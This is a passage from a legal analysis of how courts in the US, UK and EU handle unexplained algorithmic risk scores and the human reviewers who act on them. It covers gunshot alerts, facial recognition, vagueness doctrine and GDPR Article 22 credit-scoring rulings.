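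The difference is real, but it depends on what the tool's makers choose to show. If the screen showed that the prediction was based on a gun purchase in March, the officer could check whether the buyer still lived at the address.

### Anonymous tips

An unexplained score also resembles an anonymous tip. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop had a gun. Officers saw three people there, frisked the one in the plaid shirt and found a gun. The Supreme Court unanimously held the frisk unlawful. The police could not assess the caller's reputation or hold the caller responsible for a lie, and they had seen nothing suspicious themselves. The caller had correctly described someone's shirt, but the police also needed grounds to believe the claim about the gun.

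The Court was more generous to the police in *Navarette v. California* (2014). A woman called 911 to say that a pickup truck had just run her off the road. Police found the truck, followed it for about five minutes without seeing any bad driving, stopped it and found marijuana. Five justices upheld the stop. They thought the call was reliable because the woman had seen the incident herself, reported it at once and used a system that can trace and record callers. The four dissenters thought five minutes of good driving made her story less likely.

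The Detector lacks some of what the majority valued, since it can't show how it reached its conclusion and its data may be old. But engineers can trace an output to a version of the software and test thousands of other outputs from that version, which nobody can do with a person who calls once. Brennan-Marquez doubts that *J.L.* would have been decided differently if police had shown that 60% of local anonymous tips were true. This claim seems less certain than his reading of *Ybarra*, because the Court in *J.L.* objected largely that it had no way to judge the caller's reliability, and a track record is one way to judge it.

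### Gunshot alerts

Courts have already ruled on automated alerts from ShotSpotter, which are closer to a score. Police in more than 180 American cities use ShotSpotter's network of microphones to detect gunfire. According to *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), the microphones send recordings of sudden loud noises to the company's software and human examiners, who alert the police if they suspect a gunshot. Outsiders cannot see how the software works. Traffic and construction equipment can cause false alerts, and dense buildings make the system less reliable.

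An officer who stops someone near the scene infers from the alert both that someone fired a gun and that this person was involved. If alerts are right about gunfire 70% of the time, and one in ten of the people police find nearby after a real gunshot fired the gun, the chance that a given person is the shooter is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%. If alerts were always right, the chance would still be only 10%.

In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court considered a stop in Peoria, Illinois. An officer had blocked a car as it drove away from the address in a ShotSpotter gunshot alert. The court compared ShotSpotter to an anonymous tipster and doubted that one alert alone would have justified the stop. It upheld the stop because other facts supported it, including emergency calls about the shooting and the lack of other traffic at that hour.

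Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reached a similar result on 19 May 2026. According to *Reasonable Suspicion to Support a Terry Stop*, ShotSpotter reported gunfire in a residential part of Pittsburgh at about 2 a.m. in September 2019, and police made a traffic stop that led to Jamar Foster's arrest. Pennsylvania Capital-Star's *Pa. Supreme Court rules in case centered on controversial gunshot surveillance system* (2026) reports that the court was sharply divided. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Jamar Foster* (2026), Justice Kevin Dougherty wrote for the majority that the circumstances as a whole gave police reasonable suspicion, although neither the alerts nor the officers' observations would have been enough alone. Justice Christine Donohue dissented over how much weight the alert deserved. The arrest violated Foster's parole for an earlier conviction, and his lawyer told TribLive that he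 went back to prison for nearly two years.

The majority's approach is close to Rich's, since it lets an alert count but not decide the case. But a court can't judge how much an alert should count for unless it knows how often such alerts are false. The ACLU's *Commonwealth v. Foster Amicus Brief* (2024), filed in support of Foster, argued that ShotSpotter's accuracy claims look at how often the system misses a gunshot, not how often it reports one that never happened. The Innocence Project (2025) also told the court that judges in other cases had recognised the need to examine the system's reliability.

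Police records give a rough idea of what officers find when they respond to gunshot alerts. *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech* (Ramjee and Wong, 2026) reports on 5,853 alerts in Detroit between February 2018 and November 2022. Police recovered a gun after 798 of them (about 14%) and made an arrest after two. The study was still under peer review, and Detroit's police claim far more arrests for 2025, though they have given the figure as both 78 and 256. An alert that leads to no gun or arrest may still be correct, because the shooter may have left before the police arrived. That possibility also makes it less likely that the shooter is among the people still there.

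Alerts can also affect later stops. Chicago's inspector general reported in 2021 that some officers had cited the frequency of alerts in an area when explaining why they stopped or searched someone there. The alerts were meant to send officers to a shooting, but these officers treated them as a reason to suspect people in the neighbourhood. Joh (2022) asks what happens when police use automation in unplanned ways like this in *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing*.

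Maneka Sinha (2024), in *The Automated Fourth Amendment*, studied numerous state and federal court opinions on such technologies. She concludes that the law has failed to make judges examine whether they are reliable, although officers increasingly use them to decide whether a crime is happening and who committed it. She wants judges to assess reliability whenever they decide if a search or seizure was reasonable. Most people whom police stop and let go never reach a judge, so her sample can't show how courts would treat them. She therefore also recommends policies for cases that do not end in prosecution.

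Courts could require both a measured error rate and an explanation. A judge could ask what share of the alerts were correct and also what connected this driver with the gunfire.

### Furtive movements in New York

The case for explanations assumes that having to give a reason restrains officers. New York is a good place to check this, because its courts have applied a stricter rule than *Terry* since *People v. De Bour* (1976). The rule has four levels: an officer needs some objective reason even to approach a person for information, a "founded suspicion" to ask pointed questions, reasonable suspicion to forcibly stop them, and probable cause to arrest them.

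In the Columbia law journal article *Unfettered Suspicion and Racialized Policing*, Metzli Mejia (2026) analysed 146 decisions by New York's intermediate appeals courts from the ten years after *Floyd*. Mejia reduced each decision to a formula. In one, a man who matched a description and was near the scene gave police founded suspicion, and his running away raised it to reasonable suspicion. In more than 75% of the cases, the courts justified a step up in police intrusion with vague factors that were not crimes, including flight, presence in a high-crime area, "blading" (turning one's body as if to hide a weapon) and "furtive movement".

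Officers understand "furtive movement" very broadly. One testified in *Floyd* that it could include changing direction, walking in a certain way or stuttering. Another said it usually meant someone hanging out in front of a building or sitting on the benches. An officer who can use the phrase for any of these can easily meet the duty to give a reason, but a judge learns little more from that reason than from an unexplained flag.

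The study shows that appeals courts often accept the kind of reason that critics of human judgment complain about, but the 75% is not the share of street encounters that rest on such reasons. Appeals usually arise because police found something, and a court that mentions furtive movement may have had better evidence as well. The study also can't measure how many stops officers decided against because they could not have explained them.

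But even poor explanations can help an investigator. The judge in *Floyd* could see from the police's own forms that officers relied mostly on furtive movements and high-crime areas. By 2009, they were failing to name any suspected crime on 36% of the forms. From these findings and the 6% arrest rate, she concluded that the police had made a routine practice of stopping people without real suspicion. Either the forms or the arrest rate alone would have been weaker evidence. If New York's officers had been following an unexplained score, she would have had the arrest rate but much less evidence of what they thought they were looking for.

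An officer could also list a score on a stop form as one more reason, as in "furtive movement, high-crime area, high score." But the score may partly reflect past arrests in the same area, so a court that counted the score and the area as separate reasons could overestimate how much the officer knew.

### What the standards leave out

Police need reasonable suspicion or probable cause for stops, arrests and most searches, but not to decide whom to watch. As Barrett notes, a computer's prediction is not itself a search or a seizure, so police can produce one about anybody without suspicion. At the border, officers can also carry out routine searches without suspicion, so an officer may choose a traveller's suitcase because of an unexplained score and never have to defend the score in court.

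Traffic law leaves another large gap, because an officer who sees a driver break a traffic rule may stop the car whatever his real motive (*Whren v. United States*, 1996). If a score makes him curious about a driver, he can follow her until she breaks a rule. The offence then justifies the stop, and he doesn't need to mention the score. But he needs a further reason to keep her there once he has dealt with the offence.

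Police1's *When a license plate search becomes a tracking search* describes an Oklahoma case, *United States v. Kyle* (2026). A deputy noticed a rental car with California plates and looked it up in databases of licence plate scans before he had seen anything particularly suspicious. He got more than 50 records of where the car had been over about 30 days. He then saw the driver, Malisa Kyle, following another car too closely and stopped her. After giving her a warning, he held her until a drug dog arrived, and police found a large amount of methamphetamine. The government pointed to her nervousness, her smoking, the rental car and her unusual travel plans. The judge ruled that these did not distinguish her enough from innocent travellers, so the deputy had no right to prolong the stop.

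The judge also held that looking up a month of her movements was itself an unlawful search. She might have lost on that point elsewhere. In January 2026, a federal judge in Virginia upheld the use of about 175 groups of plate cameras in Norfolk, where police keep the data for 21 days and can search it without a warrant. That case is now on appeal, according to the report reposted by SoylentNews. Between the two rulings, on 29 June, the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*. According to *SCOTUS Ruling Could Be Bad News for Flock* (Ludwig, 2026), the Court held that police carry out a search when they demand phone location records from a technology company, even if the records cover only a short period. The Court did not mention plate cameras.

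These rulings may limit the data that police can feed into a score, but they don't require anyone to explain the result. That gap could matter more as companies combine their products. Reason's *Flock’s gunfire alerts raise a new Fourth Amendment question* (2026) warns about police using gunfire microphones together with license plate cameras. An officer could list every car that passed near an alert and pick one to investigate. The officer would have to justify stopping the driver, but not choosing that car.

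## Does the rule against vague laws reach a reviewer who follows scores?

American police can usually choose whom to investigate without explaining why, but a separate rule limits how much freedom a legislature can give them. Under the *vagueness doctrine*, judges strike down a law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it against anyone they dislike. An unexplained score seems open to both objections, because the person it describes doesn't know what raised it and the reviewer may not know when to act on it.

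The void-for-vagueness doctrine rests on the Constitution's guarantee that government will not take life, liberty or property without due process of law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025), the Supreme Court regards arbitrary enforcement as the more important of the doctrine's two concerns. A legislature must at least "establish minimal guidelines to govern law enforcement".

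### Vagrants, walkers and loiterers

In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the Court considered a Florida vagrancy ordinance that covered "rogues and vagabonds", "habitual loafers" and people who strolled around without lawful purpose. Police had used it to arrest two black men and two white women for "prowling by auto" when they were on their way to a nightclub. The officers denied that race had anything to do with the arrests and said the car had stopped near a used-car lot where there had been break-ins.

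The Court struck the ordinance down unanimously. Justice William Douglas wrote that it criminalised innocent habits such as walking at night and left the police almost unlimited discretion. Cities defended such laws as a way to prevent crime. Douglas replied that a legislature could not direct the police to arrest all "suspicious" persons. His reply is relevant to scores because many of them are also predictions that somebody will offend.

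*Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) concerned a California law that required people who loitered or wandered the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification if an officer had grounds to stop them. Police detained or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in less than two years. The Court accepted that the stop itself might be lawful. It objected that the law didn't specify what identification was good enough, so each officer decided on the spot whether Lawson could walk on. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a list of acceptable documents might have saved the law.

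In *City of Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the Court struck down an ordinance against loitering by gang members. An officer had to order a group to leave if it stayed in one place "with no apparent purpose" and he reasonably believed that someone in it was a gang member. Anyone who refused committed an offence. Police issued more than 89,000 of these orders in three years. Mannheimer (2020) recounts in *Vagueness as Impossibility* that the Court objected that a purpose was "apparent" only if the officer on the scene saw one. Only three justices would have struck the ordinance down for lack of notice alone, perhaps because people could avoid arrest by obeying the order.

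Chicago pointed out that internal police rules confined enforcement to certain areas. The Court did not think this was enough, because a person arrested elsewhere could not have used those rules as a defence. An agency that keeps its threshold in an internal manual may face the same objection.

### The argument for extending the doctrine

An argument for applying these cases to scores could start with the person scored. A Dutch parent did not know that a long trip to the childcare centre would raise her score, so she could not have known how to avoid a review. Mannheimer argues that most of the laws the Court has found vague share a deeper defect. Nobody could reliably obey them, because liability depended on facts people could not find out or on the purely subjective impressions of others. An unexplained score looks like a fact people cannot find out, and a reviewer's feeling about it is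 a subjective impression.

The next premise is that the reviewer has no standard. A score of 16 out of 20 doesn't settle whether she should act unless her office has decided what to do with a 16. If she has 575 flags and time for only 100, she may be as free to choose among them as the Chicago officer was to decide which people had no apparent purpose.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) seems to support both premises. A federal law raised the minimum sentence for some gun offenders to 15 years if they had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. One clause counted any felony that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and estimate its risk, without looking at what the defendant had done. The Court struck the clause down because nobody could say how to measure the risk or how much was enough. Similarly,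 a reviewer with an unexplained score and no threshold doesn't know how the score was measured or how high a score is enough.

By this argument, if a legislature may not give an officer this freedom through vague wording, an agency should not be able to give it through a score.

### Why a score is not a vague law

American courts would probably reject that conclusion, because a score does not forbid anything. If police arrest a high scorer for burglary, the score has not made the burglary statute any less clear. The cases above concern laws that define an offence or fix a penalty. Johnson (2023), in *Vagueness and Federal-State Relations*, describes the principle behind the federal cases as one about who may define crimes and fix punishments, and argues that judges must not do so in the legislature's place.

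This weakens the premise about notice most. People need to know what a criminal law forbids so that they can obey it. A parent who lives far from a childcare centre isn't disobeying anything, and she may be unable to change the characteristics that raise her score, such as her citizenship. She has good reasons to want an explanation, which would help her correct an error or complain of discrimination, but these are reasons to let her challenge a decision, which is a different protection from fair warning.

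The premise about standards is stronger, although defenders of scores can use it too. *Kolender* required minimal guidelines, and a threshold is a guideline. If a law let caseworkers hold back payments to anyone who seems "unreliable", an instruction to act only on scores above 0.9 would leave them less discretion than the word alone. Mannheimer notes that the Supreme Court allows officials to save a vague law by issuing regulations that clarify it, though he finds this odd in a doctrine meant to stop legislatures from handing their work to officials. A published threshold might therefore help a law withstand a vagueness challenge.

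That defence doesn't help if the caseworker has to pick 100 people from 575, because her freedom then comes from the length of the list, not from loose wording. Similarly, Mannheimer points out that a clear criminal statute covering a lot of ordinary conduct also lets prosecutors choose whom to punish, yet courts do not hold it unconstitutional for that reason. Johnson reports that Brennan-Marquez, who would refuse a warrant based on an unexplained prediction, has argued that many vagueness cases are really about laws that are too broad. The comparison with scores would be much stronger if courts accepted that view.

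The doctrine could still matter if a legislature wrote a score into a law. A city might, for example, make it an offence for anyone flagged by its software to stay on a street corner after an officer told him to leave. The order would give him some warning, as in Chicago, but he could not have known that he was someone an officer could order away. A court might well object. Courts also apply the doctrine to civil laws, though less strictly. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Supreme Court used it to strike down part of a deportation law. A lawyer could at least challenge, on the same ground, a statute that ended benefits for everyone whom a secret model rated as high risk.

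### Advice cannot be void

Most agencies present a score as advice, so the main obstacle to a vagueness challenge is *Beckles v. United States* (2017). Travis Beckles had been convicted of possessing a sawed-off shotgun. The federal sentencing guidelines treated him as a career offender, which raised his recommended sentence to between 30 years and life. The judge gave him 30 years. The guideline contained the same words about "serious potential risk" that the Court had struck down in *Johnson* two years earlier, but the Court let them stand in *Beckles*.

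Justice Clarence Thomas explained that the guidelines were only advisory, while the statute set the permitted range of sentences. Without guidelines, a judge could choose any sentence within that range, and no one thought such discretion was void for vagueness, so adding imprecise advice could not make it void.

The same reasoning closely fits a benefits reviewer. If the rules let her open any file she likes, a vague reason for opening a claimant's file leaves that claimant legally no worse off than no reason would.

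Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Beckles should lose, because official commentary on the guideline had named his offence, but she rejected the majority's reasoning. Judges begin with the guidelines and usually stay close to them, so in practice the wording affects how long people spend in prison. The Court had accepted this in *Peugh v. United States* (2013), when it ruled that a judge may not use a harsher advisory guideline issued after the crime. The evidence from bail courts supports Sotomayor's point about influence, since judges were more lenient when a system recommended leniency. But Thomas's argument depends on judges being free to reach the same result without the advice, even if the advice influences them.

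A patrol officer lacks that freedom, because he needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone. *Beckles* is a weaker precedent for him, but a defendant has little use for the vagueness doctrine when the officer must already have a reason for the stop. The doctrine also adds little against officials who may act without a reason, because they can rely on *Beckles*.

The Court did not decide in *Beckles* whether mandatory guidelines could be challenged as vague. An agency that ordered its staff to follow every score could not claim that the scores were only advice, but it could argue that the order left the staff nothing to decide.

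### Traffic stops without a standard

*Delaware v. Prouse* (1979) is a better starting point for someone worried about how officials choose their targets. A patrolman stopped William Prouse's car to check the licence and registration, and saw marijuana on the floor. Before the stop, the patrolman had not noticed any traffic offence or anything suspicious, and no instructions governed his choice of car. He said he had seen the car, was not answering any complaints and decided to pull it over.

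The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the stop was unreasonable. Police may not stop a driver just to check papers without reasonable suspicion. Justice Byron White identified the officer's "standardless and unconstrained discretion" as the evil to prevent. The state could still question all oncoming traffic at a roadblock, and Justice Harry Blackmun, concurring, thought police might also be able to stop every tenth car.

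Prouse only had to show that nothing controlled the officer's choice, not that any law was vague or that the officer had picked him out of prejudice. The complaint about the reviewer with 575 identical flags is similar. In dissent, Justice William Rehnquist found it strange that the state could inconvenience every driver but not a few of them. The same objection applies to an office that reduces its reviewers' discretion by making them check everyone, because it will disturb more innocent people.

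A police force could not use a drug-risk score as a substitute for suspicion merely because its officers followed the score exactly. The force might argue that the score supplies the missing standard, since officers required to stop every car scoring above 0.9 would have no more choice than officers at a roadblock. But in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Court rejected a drug checkpoint because it aimed to detect ordinary crime, even though police stopped a fixed number of cars according to a plan and had little discretion over whom to stop.

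Scores fit more easily into regulatory inspections. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court said that safety inspectors could get a warrant to inspect a workplace without suspecting that business of a violation, if they had chosen it under a general plan based on neutral criteria. A fixed scoring formula might qualify as such a plan.

*Prouse* applies more narrowly than its language suggests. The Court later made clear that the decision does not protect drivers whom police have seen break a traffic rule. It doesn't help a benefit claimant either, because opening her file is normally neither a search nor a seizure. It is the better American precedent for a driver stopped because of a score, but most reviewers in the studies work at desks.

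### Searches without suspicion in London

Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a public authority may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". Judges take this to mean that a public rule must exist and must give enough protection against arbitrary decisions. A claimant can therefore challenge the discretion itself without relying on a rule about crimes or traffic stops, even if no law has made his conduct criminal.

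Two High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), set out the case law in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a ruling on facial recognition in London. They quote the British judge Lord Bingham, who defined arbitrariness as interference based on an official's "personal whim, caprice, malice, predilection" or an improper purpose. The courts in the American cases object in nearly the same words to officers who follow their "personal predilections".

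*Gillan and Quinton v. United Kingdom* (2010) is the leading case on searches. In September 2003, police searched Kevin Gillan, a student, and Pennie Quinton, a journalist, near an arms fair in London. The Terrorism Act 2000 let officers in an authorised area search anyone for articles that could be used for terrorism, whether or not they suspected the person of carrying any. Senior officers had kept all of London authorised for years by renewing the permission whenever it expired.

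The British courts upheld the power, but the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8. Official guidance covered how to conduct a search, but not whom to search. An officer could act on a hunch, without even privately suspecting anything. The court added that because the power required no suspicion, a person would find it difficult or impossible to prove that it had been misused. The same difficulty protects the reviewer who takes 80 of her 100 cases from among foreigners, because an appeal body can't show that she broke a standard if she never had one.

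A search power can still be lawful after *Gillan* without requiring individual suspicion. In 2015, in *R (Roberts) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, the UK Supreme Court upheld a power to search people for weapons without suspecting them personally. Holgate and Farbey attribute the different result to the tighter limits on this power. A senior officer needed evidence of a danger before authorising searches, which could cover only a defined area for a limited time. Officers had to keep records and explain to each person what they were looking for and why. The Supreme Court thought these requirements would let others check whether the police had respected the person's rights.

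The most useful statement of the test for scores is Lord Sumption's in *In re Gallagher* (2019), a case about disclosing criminal records. He said a power must not be so broad that its scope depends "on the will of those who apply it". If an official decides when and against whom to use the power, some rule must govern the principles for that decision. A duty to act in every case that meets a condition doesn't raise the same problem, though it may be disproportionate, meaning that it harms people's rights more than its purpose can justify.

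Assuming that a review interferes with private life, the office needs a rule about how the reviewer chooses if she may take any 100 of the 575 flags, because she then decides against whom to use the power. If she must take the 100 with the highest scores, the objection to her discretion will largely disappear. A claimant could still argue that the scores are too unreliable to justify the intrusion.

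The notice premise also causes less trouble here. In *Malone v. United Kingdom* (1984), a telephone-tapping case, the European court accepted that foreseeability doesn't require warning people in time to avoid surveillance, but said the law must indicate the circumstances and conditions in which officials may use the power. On that approach, an agency could publish its rules for acting on scores without disclosing every indicator that a fraudster might want to know.

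### Who goes on the watchlist and where the cameras go

In live facial recognition, a camera captures the faces of people passing by, and software scores how similar each face is to photographs on a police watchlist. If a score passes a threshold, the software alerts officers. In current practice in London, officers then compare the images and decide whether to approach the person.

Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition. He lost in the Divisional Court but won in the Court of Appeal in 2020. The appeal judges found that the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over who went on the watchlist and where the cameras went. Some watchlist categories were clear enough, such as suspects and people wanted on warrants, but the list could also include "other persons where intelligence is required". The force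 had no criteria for choosing locations.

The appeal judges approved of immediately deleting data on people who did not match, and they thought the intrusion on Bridges had been negligible. He won on this point because the rules were inadequate, even though the use of the cameras in his case would otherwise have been proportionate.

South Wales Police also lost on equality law. It had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer had refused to reveal details of its training data. The force relied partly on having an officer check every match, but the judges noted that people also make mistakes in recognising faces, so the officer's review could not replace checking the system itself.

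The later London case began with a false alert. On 23 February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works to keep young people out of crime, with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail. According to Holgate and Farbey, officers doubted they had the right man but questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued the Metropolitan Police.

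The force then rewrote its policy and later settled Thompson's claim over the stop. Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over* says the new policy dropped broad watchlist categories, such as "associates" of people already listed. The lawsuit therefore led to some change, but the judges ruled only on the new policy of September 2024, not on whether the earlier one was lawful.

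The new policy allows cameras in crime hotspots, at certain protected sites and events, and in places where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. A hotspot is an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across that ranks in the top quarter of its police district either for crime or for how fast crime is rising. Cameras can also go on access routes within about 300 metres. An expert for the claimants calculated that these rules allowed cameras in 85% of London, then later revised the figure to 62%.

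Holgate and Farbey refused to admit that evidence and dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. They held that a power can be broad without being arbitrary. The policy's rules on purpose, watchlists and locations worked together, and a senior officer had to consider whether each deployment was proportionate. The claimants objected that police could identify hotspots partly from "operational experience". The judges answered that the phrase meant the force's collective knowledge applied to a specific question about crime rates, not one officer's hunch.

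The judges' reading makes sense of the policy's words, but someone who doubts a hotspot chosen from experience needs to know what that experience was, and they did not think the claimants were entitled to a breakdown of such judgments. The policy does require a written application and logs, so a supervisor could examine the decision afterwards even if the public couldn't.

Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, says the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered. One is whether officers who receive an alert have a good enough standard for deciding whom to approach. The court did not have to rule on this because the claimants challenged where the cameras went. The policy gives officers some guidance. An alert must not lead automatically to an approach, though officers are generally expected to make one, and an alert alone should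 not justify an arrest, search or detention. Officers must also consider whether poor conditions or a system fault caused the alert.

Officers who check facial recognition alerts have an easier task than most reviewers, because they can compare the two faces and ask the person for identification. The alerts are also usually right about identity. Between January and 10 September 2024, 2.1% of them were false, so their precision was almost 98%, compared with 14% in the example of 575 flags. From January to 10 October 2025, there were 12 false alerts, and in four of those cases officers did not approach the person. A policy that protects well enough against arbitrariness when officers check a face may be inadequate for a prediction of fraud, which nobody can check by looking at someone.

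The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras, because the challenge did not require it. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), police plan to mount cameras on street furniture in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, after a six-month pilot in Croydon in which more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests. Thompson said in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today’s judgment* that he would appeal.

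The Home Office's immigration software, IPIC, might be more open to challenge than the London policy, because courts require the rules behind an interference to be public and the department has withheld parts of its manuals. *Malone* gives some support to the department's reasons for secrecy, but a court would still have to decide whether the published parts gave people an adequate idea of how caseworkers use the software's recommendations.

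### Rules for the person who checks a match

The EU's Court of Justice directly considered the role of human reviewers in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case brought by a Belgian human rights group. An EU directive requires airlines to send passengers' booking details to a national police unit. The unit checks these details against databases and criteria it set in advance to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff must review each match individually before passing it to other authorities.

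The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly, partly because so many matches were false. It put the share at five out of six or more for 2018 and 2019, close to the six out of seven in the example of 575 flags.

Because so many matches were wrong, the court would not accept a human check without standards. Member states must set clear and precise rules to guide the staff who carry it out. The units must set objective criteria that let staff verify whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated process discriminated. They must also document the processing so that others can check whether it was lawful. If the individual review conflicts with the automated result, the authorities should give preference to the review where appropriate.

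These requirements address deference, since a reviewer who accepts every match has not done the check. They also address selective adherence, in which a reviewer departs from the criteria by accepting only the matches that fit her prejudices. The court also wanted consistent practice across a unit, so that a passenger's treatment would not depend on which staff member opened the file.

The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. They warned that if a system is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why it produced a match, and passengers could then lose the chance to challenge the match effectively. The American vagueness cases contain no similar limits because they are about the wording of laws, not how an official uses a machine's output.

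The ruling interprets one directive, so it does not automatically govern a benefits office. British courts also no longer have to follow new EU judgments. Under the ruling, a police unit may withhold its exact criteria from passengers during the administrative stage, but passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If a passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and the passenger must be able to as well unless that would put state security at risk.

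Toeslagen's self-learning childcare model would have had difficulty meeting these standards, especially since its reviewers could not check whether a parent was on their list because of citizenship.

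## Does a human reviewer take a decision outside the rules on automated decisions?

In the passenger-data case, the EU's judges set standards for the staff who check a match. Many other rules protect people only from decisions that a machine takes alone or nearly alone, so an agency may be able to avoid them by having a person review the score. A reviewer who approves everything would satisfy a rule that only requires a human to be present.

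### The word "solely"

The best known of these rules is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may take such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Even then there must be safeguards, such as the chance to have a human step in and to contest the result. The person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

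The answer depends mostly on what "solely" means in these rules. Suppose two offices use the same model to stop benefits. In the first, the software stops the payment automatically. In the second, it sends a recommendation to a clerk, who accepts 99 out of 100 recommendations after a quick look. If the clerk's quick look is enough to make the decision a human one, a claimant in the second office has no clear right to learn how the model works, even though her benefit was stopped for the same reason as that of a claimant in the first.

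A sensible reason for the limit is that almost every official decision now involves a computer, and a rule that covered them all would also apply to a caseworker who looks up an address. Some reviewers contribute a great deal to the decision, like the hotline workers in Allegheny County who noticed when a family's score was too low. But it is difficult to tell them apart from a clerk who accepts every score.

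In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection regulators wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case about drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had examined the cases, but the court was not persuaded that staff involvement was much more than symbolic.

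Some steps have no human reviewer, even in an office with many reviewers. The Dutch childcare benefits office, for example, put payments on hold without one. From May 2018, a parent could have argued that the hold was itself a solely automated decision, since waiting months for the money could well count as a significant effect. The office might have replied that Dutch law authorised its checks, and a court would then have had to examine what safeguards that law contained.

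### When producing the score is the decision

Article 22 is harder to apply when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), concerns SCHUFA, a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions.

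SCHUFA could therefore turn OQ away by saying that it had only supplied a score, and the lender could turn her away by saying that it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she took the authority to court.

The German court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. Applying Article 22, the CJEU read "decision" broadly, to include any measure that significantly affects someone. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, and the German court had found that the bank refused applicants with too low a score in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that producing a score already counts as the decision where the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit.

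The judges were concerned that people would be less protected if only the lender's action counted as a decision. The scoring company would not have to give its reasons, and the lender generally could not because it didn't have them. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions to produce such scores lawfully. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring provided one, and that court had already expressed serious doubts.

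### How strongly must the reviewer rely on the score?

The ruling rests on the German court's description of how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The score therefore comes under Article 22 if reviewers defer to it and may fall outside if they often ignore it. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study overrode the system so often that a European court would probably not find that a similar score determined the outcome. Most of those judges did not improve the decision, but the test doesn't depend on whether they do.

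An average can also hide reviewers who follow the score only for some people. Suppose a bank's clerks refuse 95% of foreigners with low scores but only 45% of citizens with the same scores, and the two groups are equally large. The clerks refuse 70% of low scorers overall, well short of "almost all", yet for a foreigner the score practically decides the matter. A court could look at the refusal rate for the claimant's own group instead, but someone would first have to collect the figures by nationality.

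In public offices, a bad outcome is often possible only for people who are flagged, but still unlikely for any one of them. For example, the reviewer with 575 flags and time to investigate 100 people can investigate only about 17% of those flagged, so a flag is far less decisive than a low SCHUFA score was. But if the reviewer may open only flagged files, nobody is investigated without a flag. It is unclear whether this gives the flag a determining role, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

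It is also unclear how far the ruling helps when an agency produces its own scores, as the Dutch one did. The CJEU was concerned with three parties, one of which had the reasons while another took the decision. An agency with its own model holds the reasons and also takes the decision, so a claimant can ask it for them. The broad reading of "decision" could still apply, because a caseworker may know as little about her own agency's model as a bank clerk knows about SCHUFA's.

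### What the scored person can ask for

A second credit case established what a company must explain once Article 22 applies. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), from the CJEU's press office, describes an Austrian mobile phone operator that refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least had not adequately explained why it couldn't. When she tried to enforce that decision, the court handling the matter asked the CJEU what the company had to do.

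The judges ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because a formula is neither concise nor intelligible. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a detailed description of every step in the calculation would fail for the same reason. The company must also explain any difference between the result it told the customer and the one it actually used.

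The ruling suggests telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a benefits office could tell a parent that her score was 0.83 but would have been 0.72 if the childcare centre had been in her own town. She could then check whether the office had the right address. If the office also told her that changing her income made no difference to the score, she would know that her income had not affected it.

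A company that wants to protect a trade secret must now show the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. The CJEU ruled that a national law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. Under these rules, SCHUFA would have struggled to defend its flat refusal to disclose its factors, though a regulator could still decide to keep some details from the customer.

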